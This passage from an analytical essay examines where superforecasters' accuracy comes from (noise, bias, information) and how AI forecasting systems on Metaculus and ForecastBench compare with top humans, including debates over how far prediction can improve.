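On BIN's own scale, where an omniscient forecaster would have an information level of 1, the untrained volunteers had 0.32 and the superforecasters 0.60. Noise fell from 1.02 to 0.28. The untrained volunteers also overestimated the chance of change, and superforecasters probably had less bias, though the model gives this only a 90% probability. The improvement in the expected Brier score breaks down as follows:

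| Source of the superforecasters' advantage | Reduction in the untrained volunteers' expected Brier score | Share of the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Less noise | 23.5% | about a half |
| Less bias | 15.0% | about a third |
| More information | 8.1% | about a sixth |

Information contributes so little, even though its level nearly doubled, because it does little to help a noisy forecaster. If someone's forecasts swing wildly between 0% and 100% for irrelevant reasons, even perfect information won't help her until the swings stop. The contribution of each component therefore depends on which one improves first. Satopää and colleagues averaged over all six possible orders, a method from game theory known as the Shapley value. This convention is reasonable, but another would give different shares.

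The model also fits imperfectly. It gets the gap between the two groups about right, but its figures imply that the untrained volunteers should have scored about 0.25, and they scored 0.19. The rough ranking of the three components is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

The training experiment supports the emphasis on noise. Among volunteers who worked alone, the course lowered the average Brier score from 0.21 to 0.19. Nearly all of the improvement came from less noise, and none came from more information. The course taught probability for an hour and included no news about Serbia or Russia, so the gain was strictly one of capability. Working in teams helped more, lowering trained volunteers' average score from 0.19 to 0.14 and improving all three components. This is less surprising, since team members could tell each other what they had read. The size of these effects is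 still open to dispute. Hauenstein and colleagues (2024) examine how uncontrolled differences in method affect the conclusions about teams and training.

Earlier accounts, including some by Tetlock and Mellers themselves, portrayed superforecasters as people who pick up subtle clues that others miss. The BIN results suggest that their advantage instead comes mostly from not being misled by things that don't matter.

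### Did they beat analysts who had secret information?

The best-known claim about superforecasters is that they beat professional intelligence analysts by about 30%, even though the analysts could read classified material. If true, this would be striking evidence that good reasoning can make up for missing information. The figure became public in 2013, when someone leaked it to *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius. Mellers, Tetlock and others later repeated it in an academic paper, citing a study by Goldstein and colleagues.

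That study did not test superforecasters separately. The Good Judgment Project's best method used forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters. On 139 questions, its average error score was 0.15, against 0.23 for a prediction market inside the intelligence services. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the evidence, first described this as a win for superforecasters, but Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022) corrected the description after readers objected.

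The two groups' forecasts were also combined differently. The Project gave more weight to people with good records and then "extremized" the result, pushing it away from 50%. If five people each say 70% for different good reasons, together they have more evidence than any one of them, so 70% is too cautious. The Project's usual formula averages the logarithms of their odds and multiplies the average by a number estimated from earlier questions. If that number is 2, odds of 7 to 3 become 49 to 9, or about 84%. The analysts' market had no such correction, and apparently few people traded on it.

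The volunteers' advantage disappeared when Goldstein and colleagues compared their prediction market with the analysts' market. The two did about equally well, and a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. The winning method had also been picked after the results were known, although several of the Project's other methods came within 2% of it.

Only the analysts had access to classified material, so a tie could mean that this material contains little signal about questions like these, or that it contains a good deal the analysts failed to use. One commenter on the review, who had co-written a white paper on intelligence forecasting, gave two reasons why they might have failed. Analysts chose their own questions, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa may have been betting on the price of the rouble for fun. Experiments also show that people give information more weight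 when they think it is secret, regardless of its quality.

Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, looked at the value of intelligence reports more directly. Five analysts made their own forecasts, then read the reports and estimated the probabilities the reports implied. On average, reading the reports did not make the analysts more accurate. Stastny and Lehner also concluded that the intelligence services' prediction market was more accurate than the reports.

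Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, disputed the second conclusion. Analysts who forecast well on their own also tended to find accurate forecasts in the reports, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five analysts. The measured accuracy of the reports therefore depended heavily on who read them. This weakens the case against the reports, but it also shows why secret evidence can help so little in practice. Readers must decide what a word like "likely" means in a report, and poor forecasters may misjudge it.

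There is little evidence that superforecasters beat experts in general, whether or not the experts have secret information. The only study that technicalities and colleagues found comparing a crowd of skilled forecasters with a crowd of experts was unpublished, and the forecasters' advantage was about 3%. They suspect that expertise matters more in technical fields such as machine learning, where superforecasters have since underestimated progress.

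### How far ahead does skill reach?

Tetlock has also described the superforecasters' advantage in terms of time. In his book *Superforecasting*, he reports that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead. In a later seminar, he said that superforecasters did about as well at 400 days as regular people did at about 80. Depending on the version, superforecasters could look roughly three to five times as far ahead with similar accuracy.

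This result reflects how poorly ordinary people forecast events that are close at least as much as it reflects exceptional foresight. The untrained volunteers were still doing worse than the 20% rule with a month to go. Such forecasts are not hard to match from much further away, especially on questions where the status quo usually holds. AI Impacts also warns that the same ratio may not apply to other kinds of question.

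Satopää and colleagues found that 60 days before an event, superforecasters had less noise and less bias than trained teams of ordinary volunteers, but not much more information. Their lead in information grew as the event approached. This makes sense if much of the useful evidence appears late, because even skilled forecasters can't use evidence that doesn't exist yet.

In the last ten days, superforecasters became more biased than the ordinary teams because they pushed their forecasts too close to zero. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the superforecasters were trying to finish first. A forecaster who believes an event has a 5% chance can say 0.5% and get a slightly better score 19 times out of 20. This gives her a worse score in the long run but a better chance of finishing first this year.

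In Tetlock's earlier research on political experts, the accuracy of their forecasts fell towards chance about five years ahead. He has written that there is no evidence that anyone can predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, beyond "the excruciatingly obvious", and he compares the problem to the butterfly effect.

In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published a test of long-range forecasts about things that change slowly, which gave forecasters a better chance. The forecasts, made in 1988 and 1997, were about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would move over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy fell faster on the topics where expertise had given no advantage at shorter range. A plausible reason is that a nuclear programme takes many years and leaves evidence that specialists can recognise.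 Borders often move when a state suddenly collapses, as the Soviet Union did in 1991. How far ahead political events can be forecast may therefore depend on the topic, just as it depends on the type of weather.

### Where consistency runs out

Reducing noise contributes most to the superforecasters' advantage, but noise cannot fall below zero, and they are already fairly close to that limit. Using their estimates for superforecasters, Satopää and colleagues' formula gives an expected Brier score of about 0.13 at 30 days (somewhat worse than the real score, as with the untrained volunteers). Removing the remaining noise and bias without changing the information lowers this to about 0.10, a reduction of just over a fifth, which is the most that further discipline could achieve.

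Much of this reduction may not require greater intelligence either. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simply averaging people's forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise. When different irrelevant headlines sway different people, their errors partly cancel. Averaging can't correct a mistake that everyone shares, such as overreacting to the same opinion poll, but an editor with a record of past forecasts often could.

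To improve further, superforecasters would have to raise their level of information from 0.60 towards 1. Some of the information they lack did not exist 30 days before the outcome, such as a decision that a president had yet to make. Some may have been in public documents that they missed or misread. BIN cannot separate the two, because it measures only how closely forecasts follow outcomes. A better reasoner with access to the same documents could recover what the superforecasters missed in them, but not the president's decision.

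## Have AI forecasters improved through better models or better information?

Researchers can test by experiment whether an AI forecaster's errors come from missing evidence or from misreading it, which the BIN model could not show for superforecasters. They can replace the language model and keep the same news feed, or cut off the news and keep the same model. They can also change the scaffold, the program around the model that runs its searches, splits up the question and combines several forecasts.

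### How close are AI forecasters to the best humans?

Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly sets a team of ten leading AI systems, or "bots", against ten "Pros", human forecasters whom it chose for their past accuracy. Typical questions in 2026 were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. The bots' score on a yes-or-no question is

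100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / Pros' probability for what happened)

Zero is therefore a tie, and a negative score means that the Pros did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

At a score of −20, the bots typically gave about 57% to an outcome to which the Pros gave 70%. At −1.25, they gave it about 69%. The Pros' lead in Q2 2025 was very unlikely to be luck (Metaculus put the p-value at 0.00001). In spring 2026, the 95% interval for the bots' score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team might have been better. The Pros did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. Nine of the ten Pros individually outscored every bot. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports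 that only four of them did so in the next tournament, although the team scores had hardly changed since spring.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts, and the other half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above them on market questions, which no AI system had done before.

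But the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, while the newer AI systems answered later questions. The institute adjusts for the difficulty of the questions, but it warns that this comparison becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 and seems not to have published results yet. In November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* still cited ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup to support its claim that AI systems equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions. It expresses less confidence about questions of the form "if this happens, will that?"

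The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest open to humans and AI systems. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, told reporters he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. According to the Hindustan Times, he beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The humans who enter the cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions reach only about four months ahead.

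AI forecasters have clearly improved, but these results don't show why, because developers changed their models, search tools and scaffolds between the 2025 and 2026 tournaments.

### The same news with a different model

For the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus ran 65 bots of its own that used different language models but the same prompt of about 30 lines. Most of them got their news from the same service, AskNews. Each bot made five forecasts per question and submitted a combination of them. The highest-scoring bot used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and averaged 11.3 points against the other in-house bots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.9 and OpenAI's older o3 scored 8.5, but these scores were too close to GPT-5.1's to show which model was best.

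Comparing a newer model with an older one doesn't isolate capability perfectly, because the newer model has usually learned from more recent text and may bring newer facts to a question as well as better reasoning. Letting the same model think for longer is a cleaner test. Metaculus compared standard and higher-reasoning versions of eight models, and the higher-reasoning version scored higher every time. GPT-5.1, for example, scored 11.3 with high reasoning and 4.6 without it. If extra reasoning made no difference, the chance of eight wins out of eight would be 1 in 256, assuming independent results, but these results are not fully independent because the bots all answered the same questions.

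Both versions of each model had the same training and the same kind of news, so the improvement must have come almost entirely from extra computation. This means the standard bots' forecasts were limited by capability.

In the early tournaments, the choice of model mattered more than the scaffold developers built around it. Metaculus's own simple bots came fourth with GPT-4o in Q3 2024, first with o1 in Q1 2025 and second out of 96 with o3 the next quarter. By autumn 2025, 34 of the 39 developers who answered Metaculus's *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* were using a leading model, and the scaffold made a much larger difference. The five best bots with elaborate scaffolds beat a simple bot by 5 to 11 points per question. Simple bots had been gaining about 0.9 points a month from new models, so a good scaffold added as much as roughly six months to a year of progress in the models.

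Models may still have been as important for accuracy as before. If forecasters all use the same model, it can't explain why some are more accurate than others, but it may make them all more accurate.

The spring 2026 results suggest that newer models in simple bots account for only a small part of the bot team's gain on the Pros. The team had gained about 19 points since Q2 2025, when o3 was the leading model, but o3 was only about 3 points behind the best newer model when both used the same simple prompt. The two scales are close enough to compare. Much of the rest of the gain probably came from better scaffolds, and from newer models being better at using them. Metaculus reports a clear shift in this ability since autumn 2025.

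This estimate is rough because the tournaments used different questions and the margins of error are wide. Developers could also switch to newer models during the spring tournament, while Metaculus left its own bots unchanged. Nine of the ten highest-ranked developers who answered the spring survey were using GPT-5.4.

### Better forecasts without new evidence

A scaffold can improve a forecast without finding new evidence. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater in which several copies of a language model research a question independently. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a single copy had a Brier score of 0.118. Averaging the forecasts of ten copies lowered the score to 0.114, because averaging reduces noise in AI forecasts, as it does in human ones.

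Language models' forecasts also tend to be too close to 50%. Alur and colleagues found that a model would often give 60% where something like 85% was warranted. They corrected this with a fixed formula that pushed forecasts away from 50%, as the Good Judgment Project had done, so that 70% became 81%. This improved the system's score from 0.114 to 0.108 (lower is better), while the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.111. The formula added no news, but it moved the system from slightly behind the superforecasters to slightly ahead of them, although the final difference was too small to be statistically clear. The system stayed ahead when Alur and colleagues applied the correction that most improved the superforecasters' score.

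Metaculus found that combining bots helps only up to a point. In spring 2026 the top bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pros, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, and in the summer tournament a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Weaker bots add errors that the better ones did not make.

### Taking away the news

Alur and colleagues also tested their system with and without search. In August 2025 they asked it about live prediction markets, blocking its access to the prices. On the 64 markets that closed within eleven days of the first forecasts, its Brier score was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it (lower is better). The market prices scored 0.111.

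This result strongly supports the information side, but missing information doesn't explain all of it. The system without search scored worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50%, which means it was confidently wrong. At least 0.11 of the 0.26 it lost was a capability shortfall, because it could have avoided that much by recognising how little it knew.

The test was also small, and recent news matters most for markets that are about to close. Another 1,750 markets were still open, so Alur and colleagues compared the forecasts for them with market prices instead of outcomes. The average squared difference was 0.052 with search and 0.091 without, a much less extreme gap.

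Removing search mattered even less on the ForecastBench questions, raising the Brier score only from 0.114 to 0.123. One likely reason is that the model's knowledge was more current for these questions. OpenAI's o3, the best off-the-shelf model that Alur and colleagues found for them, had a knowledge cutoff of May 2024. The ForecastBench questions date from two months after that cutoff, in July 2024, while the live test came almost 15 months after it.

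The events in the ForecastBench test had already happened, so a search could turn up the answer. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of search results revealed something about the outcome. When they removed every suspicious forecast, the score hardly changed.

The system's score also depended on how it searched. With the weaker of two search services and a few queries written in advance, it scored 0.122, barely better than with no search. Letting the model choose each query based on earlier results improved the score to 0.118 with the same service. The better service gave 0.117 with fixed queries and 0.114 when the model chose queries as it went. Earlier researchers had mostly used fixed queries, which helps explain why they found no benefit from search.

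Metaculus found no clear winner when it gave DeepSeek-R1, an older model, eleven search setups in spring 2026. Perplexity's Sonar Pro averaged 3.5 points and AskNews 3.2, with margins of error larger than the scores. This is only weak evidence that information doesn't matter, because search companies index many of the same articles, and changing the provider may barely change the information the model gets. The test was also too imprecise to detect moderate effects. Even the bot that did no research was not clearly worse than the one with AskNews.

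Adding sources may help more than changing them. In the autumn 2025 survey, the number of research sources a bot used had a correlation of 0.42 with its score. Prize winners used 1.75 sources on average, and the others used one. More diligent developers might simply have added more sources, but the hours that developers reported working had almost no correlation with their scores. The winners' bots did, however, call their language models about 28 times per question, compared with 7 for the others, so the bots with more sources may also have done more reasoning. (In the spring 2026 survey, using GPT-5.4 had a correlation of 0.42 too. None of that survey's results remained significant after Metaculus allowed for having tested 33 of them.)

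### How much did they borrow from the market?

On its market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters unusually strong evidence, the market's price ten days before their forecasts are due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how much this helps, using 423,396 forecasts on questions settled by August 2026. The analysis is a forum post rather than a peer-reviewed paper, but Dominus published the code, so others can check it.

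ForecastBench reports accuracy on a scale called the Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

On ForecastBench, a perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50. For market questions, ForecastBench adjusts the Brier score for difficulty by comparing each forecaster's error with the market price's error on the day the forecasts were due. This lets us calculate what a forecaster would score by repeating the price in the prompt.

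| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own simple models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Someone who repeats the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (2024) | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

ForecastBench ran its simple models twice on the same questions, once with the market price and once without. Dominus found that the price improved their index by a median of 15.7 points and helped in 29 of 30 runs. The models were hardly better than a coin flip without the price, and even when they had it, they did worse than someone who just repeated it, so their own reasoning made their forecasts less accurate than the price they were given.

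These simple models could not search, however, so the price may have been the only recent news they had. Alur and colleagues tested search and prices together on 76 market questions from ForecastBench, and their Brier scores (where lower is better) suggest that a system with good search depends much less on the price:

| | Without the price | With the price |
|---|---|---|
| Without search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
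| With search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The price alone scored 0.096. The full system did better even without access to the price, and access improved its score by only 0.010. Alur and colleagues say that access to the price strongly reduces the benefit of search, because the price already reflects much of the news. But in their figures the benefit falls only slightly, from 0.031 to 0.028, and both numbers are imprecise because the test had just 76 questions.

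Most entrants did much worse. Dominus tested 527 sets of forecasts against the market and found that 442 were significantly worse. None was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, a few forecasters out of hundreds would seem to beat the market by luck, even if none were better than it.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before the correction. Other people had singled out both before Dominus ran the tests, so it is fair to consider them separately. Considered that way, the results are reasonable evidence that each one's forecasts contained information that the market's didn't.

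The test was also harsher than the post's summary suggests. Dominus writes that the 442 did worse than the price they had been shown, but the test compared them with the price on the due date, which was ten days newer and more accurate. Even against the older price, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries, or about three quarters, did no better than someone who copied it.

Much of the skill that ForecastBench measures on market questions may therefore come from traders, since a model that reads the market price benefits from their work. But the superforecasters saw the prices too. One of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

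A model can agree with the market without having copied it. On about half of the market questions, the price was within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and any competent forecaster would give roughly the same probability.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, disputes the claim of parity. It sells superforecasters' services, so it would lose business if clients came to believe a cheap program was just as good. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* pointed out that superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August they trailed Cassi's system by a point. Their index had fallen to 75.6, though their forecasts had not changed. It fell because ForecastBench uses the market's average error to calculate everyone's index, and markets predicted the newer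 questions less accurately.

After the institute's July announcement, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that AI systems that keep improving were being compared with human forecasts from 2024. The superforecasters who made those forecasts had worked largely alone and hardly updated them, whereas they normally work in teams and update often. These are fair criticisms of ForecastBench, given how much teamwork helped in the original tournaments. They are less persuasive against Metaculus, whose Pros answered new questions in 2026, had three days for each one and could read each other's forecasts and comments. The bots finished almost level with the Pros even though they had only an hour and a half and could not see the Pros' forecasts.

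Good Judgment also argued that many of the "market questions" are about looking up data, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, while its clients ask about new situations with little data. It said it had not found language models equal to superforecasters in its client work, but it acknowledged that the sample was small, and outsiders can't check the finding.

Its other evidence was a test by the *Financial Times*, which compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The AI did about as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment emphasises that in September 2025 its superforecasters gave a 100% chance to a rate cut that did happen, while the market was in the low 90s. But saying 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score on that question by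 only 0.006, and one correct forecast is not enough to tell whether the superforecasters were right to be certain.

### Profits as evidence

If a price already reflects what everyone knows, an AI system that keeps making money by betting against it must be adding something. Several startups say their systems make money this way. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* identifies him as co-founder Theo Summer. FutureSearch reported a 6% gain since June on a $100,000 portfolio. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander describes a founder who said his company was beating the stock market by 25%, but adds that this could be luck.

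The companies, which sell forecasts to hedge funds and other customers, supplied these figures themselves. Journalists also hear more from people who made a fortune than from people who lost $35. A gambler who kept staking everything on fair bets would have about a 1-in-55,000 chance of turning $35 into $1.94 million, so about 18 in a million such gamblers would manage it. Summer may well have been skilful, but nobody can tell from the final sum how many bets he made, how risky they were or how many other people tried something similar.

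A real trading advantage may come from speed rather than better judgement. A program that reads an announcement a few seconds before other traders can profit by trading at the old price, even if it is no better at predicting unannounced events. Identifying the source of the profits would require a record of each bet, the price at the time and the evidence the system had.

### Does search count as information or as capability?

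Robert de Neufville, who works with Preseen, has changed his mind about what makes a good forecaster. In his newsletter, Telling the Future (2026), he writes that AI systems generally have worse judgement than people but do far more research, completing in half an hour what would take him a week. For one Metaculus Cup question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic in documents from Ethiopia's election board. For another, it monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels.

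Whether this advantage is information or capability depends on what evidence counts as available. If only what the system has already read counts, the Ethiopian documents are new information, and no amount of thought about the English-language press would have replaced them. If everything on the public web counts, every forecaster had access to the documents, and most didn't use them because they couldn't read Amharic or didn't have the time. Finding and reading them is then a capability, much like noticing a combination on a chessboard.

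The experiments with search fit the second view better than the 3.6-fold difference first suggests. Alur and colleagues' system forecast better with the same search service when its model chose its own queries. The articles it found gave it more information, but it found them by choosing more intelligently what to look for. A stronger model may also get more out of the same article. Researchers could separate these effects by giving a weaker model exactly the documents that a stronger one had found. If the weaker model then forecast just as well, the stronger model's advantage would lie in finding evidence. Otherwise, at least part of the advantage would lie in interpreting it.

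Some evidence does not depend on skill in this way. Mantic, a British startup, gives its system data from behind paywalls, which a more intelligent system without a subscription could not read. De Neufville also notes that AI systems still can't open some web pages that any person can, and that this should be fairly easy to fix. An AI company can remove both limits by paying for a subscription or improving its system's browser, without making the model more intelligent.

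## How much room is left above the best forecasters?

AI forecasters have roughly caught up with the best human forecasters, and they may now level off or keep improving. Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to level off near the human level, at least in geopolitics. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they made the same prediction about AI's ability to persuade people to act against their own self-interest.

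"AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that machines far outperform people at chess and attributes this to how slowly people calculate. It argues that few real-world tasks reward fast calculation as much. In forecasting and persuasion, it argues, most of the remaining error comes from chance, so trained people already do almost as well as possible.

The prediction is harder to refute than it looks. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with trained humans who may work in teams and use simple automated tools, and they say it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. That allowance could be large. On the BIN model's figures, an individual superforecaster who got rid of all noise and bias would lower her expected Brier score by about a fifth without learning anything new. An AI could beat her by that margin just by avoiding noise and bias, and Narayanan and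 Kapoor might say that it had only avoided a minor human weakness.

### Football, baseball and films

Some of the best evidence for a low ceiling is older than modern language models. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared betting and prediction markets with very simple statistical models on more than 7,000 American football games, 19,633 baseball games and the opening weekends of 97 films. These events are frequent, and people care a great deal about predicting them. In 2008 gamblers in Nevada bet more than $1.1 billion on football alone.

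The football model used only the home advantage and the two teams' recent records:

chance of a home win = 0.58 + (home team's win rate − visitors' win rate) / 2

The win rates cover each team's last 16 games. A home team that has won 12 of them, playing visitors that have won 4, gets an 83% chance of winning. The model doesn't include injuries, the weather or who is playing. The film model used the number of screens and the number of web searches in the week before the opening.

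The table gives root-mean-square errors, so lower is better. The crude forecast treats every game or film alike, except that it accounts for home advantage in sports.

| What they predicted | Crude forecast | Simple model | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, final points difference | 14.5 | 13.7 | 13.3 |
| Baseball, chance of a home win | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Films, logarithm of revenue | 1.90 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

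The markets' error was about 3% lower than the simple model's for football and 6% lower for films. For baseball, the errors were equal to two decimal places. Goel and colleagues concluded that extra information brings steeply diminishing returns and that there may be "rather severe limits to prediction".

These percentages make the markets look worse than they were. Measured by R², the football model explained about 11% of the variation that the crude forecast left unexplained, and the market explained 16%, about half as much again. The real support for Goel and colleagues' view is that both figures are low. Films were much more predictable. The crude forecast was typically wrong by a factor of nearly seven, while the model and the market were both wrong by a factor of about two.

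None of this measures how good the best possible forecast would be. Goel and colleagues checked the football market for obvious mistakes by combining its predictions with the teams' identities, and the combination did no better than the market alone. That rules out a simple bias for or against particular teams, but injury reports or hours of match video could still hold useful information that neither the gamblers nor the model had extracted. Different methods can all stop improving at about the same accuracy, well below what the evidence allows, as they did in predicting protein structure before AlphaFold.

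### A low ceiling in one place

Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the study, still expects AI to become only slightly better than the best human forecasters. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, published in AGI Friday in July 2026, he compares most of the predictions people care about to forecasting next month's weather.

Reeves nevertheless expects AI to become "wildly superhuman at most things". He thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to treat chess as a special case and forecasting as typical. In his view, forecasting is the exception, and chess, mathematics and programming are early signs of what will happen nearly everywhere else. He compares their argument to saying that superintelligence can't matter much because AI will never beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill.

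Scott Alexander proposed a different reading in an earlier post on Astral Codex Ten. If AI forecasters level off at the top human level, he wrote, there may be something special about that level, and Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about persuasion and research too. If the forecasters keep improving, people should worry that AI will also far surpass humans at other skills.

Reeves is right that a plateau would be hard to interpret. It could mean that human ability is close to the best possible in most fields, or just that the information needed for better forecasts does not exist yet. Only the first explanation would have much bearing on how well AI could write software or design a drug. Continued gains would be easier to interpret, because they would contradict both Reeves's forecast and Narayanan and Kapoor's.

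Reeves also qualifies his view of the ceiling. He writes in his main text that not even a superintelligence could do much better than a simple rule at predicting a game between two top teams. But in a footnote he allows that "maybe all bets are off for an actual superintelligence" and limits his claim to the next couple of years, so his case is strongest as a forecast about the next few AI systems.

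Alexander accepts that chaos sets some limit on prediction. He replied to a commenter on Astral Codex Ten that nobody can predict the weather six months ahead, but that forecasts six days ahead have improved greatly since 1990. He wrote that it is unclear whether the limit is close to present skill or "light-years beyond it".

### Are sports a fair comparison?

In his August reply to Reeves, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander argues that leagues deliberately make sports hard to predict. They use salary caps and player drafts to keep the teams even, because nobody would watch a sport in which the tallest athlete always won. As a result, even the best team sometimes loses to the worst. Politics has no such rules, and anyone can be nearly certain that the United States won't bomb Canada next month.

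Goel and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They looked separately at football games between a team with a winning record and a team with a losing one, which made up about 37% of the total. The crude forecast's error rose to 15.1 points, but the two markets still had only a small advantage over the simple model, with errors of 13.0 and 13.2 points compared with 13.5. Rules that keep teams even can't be the whole explanation, because baseball had no salary cap and its games were even harder to predict than football's, and because film studios don't try to make their revenue uncertain.

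Alexander also notes that the sports markets' Brier scores were about 0.04 better than always saying 50%, while those of Metaculus's professional forecasters were 0.13 better. He concludes that the professionals have already removed three times as much uncertainty as the sports data suggest is possible.

Much of that difference may come from the questions rather than from skill. In the tournament data on superforecasters, giving every change from the status quo a 20% chance would have beaten the 50% rule by about 0.09. The Metaculus questions were different, so this figure doesn't carry over exactly, but it suggests that a good part of the 0.13 comes from knowing that most dramatic things don't happen. Alexander's comparison shows that geopolitics is easier to forecast than football, but it is weaker evidence about how much a better reasoner could add.

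### Alexander's three anchors

Alexander then guesses how good the best possible AI forecaster might be, using a Metaculus scale on which GPT-4 scores 0, the professionals about 35 and a perfect forecaster about 100. He makes three guesses, which he calls "anchors". For each, he takes an observed gap and adds one of similar size above the best humans.

- The first anchor is the gap between simple models and markets in Goel and colleagues' study, which would put the best AI at 56.
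- The next is the gap between ordinary superforecasters and Samotsvety, a small team of exceptionally successful forecasters, which gives 65.
- The last comes from chess. Programs can now beat top humans after giving up about 2.4 pawns at the start, which Alexander rounds up to three. He reckons that three pawns is about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. Adding three times the gap between the professionals and Samotsvety gives roughly 85.

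He illustrates these scores with a hypothetical prediction market that gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen. The best possible AI would give that event 54%, 56% or 62% on average, depending on the anchor.

An average of 54% sounds hardly worth having, but this is misleading, because the AI would not say 54% every time. Suppose the market is at 50% on many questions and half of the events happen. The AI is calibrated and gives each event its own probability p. High values of p are then more common among the events that happen than among those that don't. Averaging over only the events that happen gives each p a weight proportional to p itself:

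average forecast on events that happen = E[p²] / E[p] = (0.25 + Var(p)) / 0.5 = 0.5 + 2Var(p)

For this to be 54%, the variance must be 0.02, so the AI's forecasts typically differ from the market's by √0.02, or about 14 percentage points. An AI that forecast 64% half the time and 36% the other half would have roughly this variance. Its expected Brier score would be 0.25 − 0.02, or 0.23.

| Anchor | Average forecast on events that happen | Typical distance from the market | Expected Brier score (market: 0.25) |
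|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model to market | 54% | 14 points | 0.23 |
| Superforecasters to Samotsvety | 56% | 17 points | 0.22 |
| Chess | 62% | 24 points | 0.19 |

Even a system at the lowest anchor would give a trader a large advantage. She could often pay 50 cents for a contract worth 64, at least until other traders bought the same system. But these figures are for questions on which the market is undecided. The gains would be much smaller on the many questions with prices near 0% or 100%. For example, a market that correctly stands at 95% has an expected Brier score of only 0.0475, and no forecaster could improve on it by more than that.

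Alexander's arithmetic for the first anchor is about right. If the root-mean-square error fell by 3% to 6% on questions where the market is at 50%, the average forecast for events that happen would rise to between 53% and 56%, close to his 54%. But this gives no reason to expect the next advance in forecasting to be as large as the one from simple models to markets, and Goel and colleagues' finding of diminishing returns suggests that it could be smaller.

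The other two anchors depend heavily on Samotsvety's score, which Alexander puts between 40 and 50. The 50 comes from the team's own account of its record, and the 40 from a reviewer who thought the team would do worse in messier conditions. At 50, Samotsvety leads the professionals by 15 points and the second anchor is 65, but at 40 the lead shrinks to 5 points and the anchor drops to 45. The chess anchor could be anywhere from 55 to 95. Alexander says the scores are approximate and that he guessed some of them with help from AI.

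In chess the only obstacle is calculation. The chess anchor, which puts top forecasters "three pawns" below the limit, also assumes that the news contains a comparable amount of signal they have missed, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny. All the anchors extrapolate from past gains in skill, and none of them measures how much signal the evidence contains.

Another disagreement is over whether such gains would matter. Goel and colleagues doubt that improvements of a few percent in root-mean-square error would much affect business or policy decisions, which usually have other sources of error. Alexander says he would be "very excited" by the 54% anchor, which is an improvement of about 4%. He could therefore agree with Narayanan and Kapoor on exactly how good AI forecasters had become and still disagree with them about whether the AIs had meaningfully outperformed people.

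### Did forecasters miss public evidence about AI?

Forecasts of AI progress may be the best place to look for predictive information that top forecasters have missed. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025.

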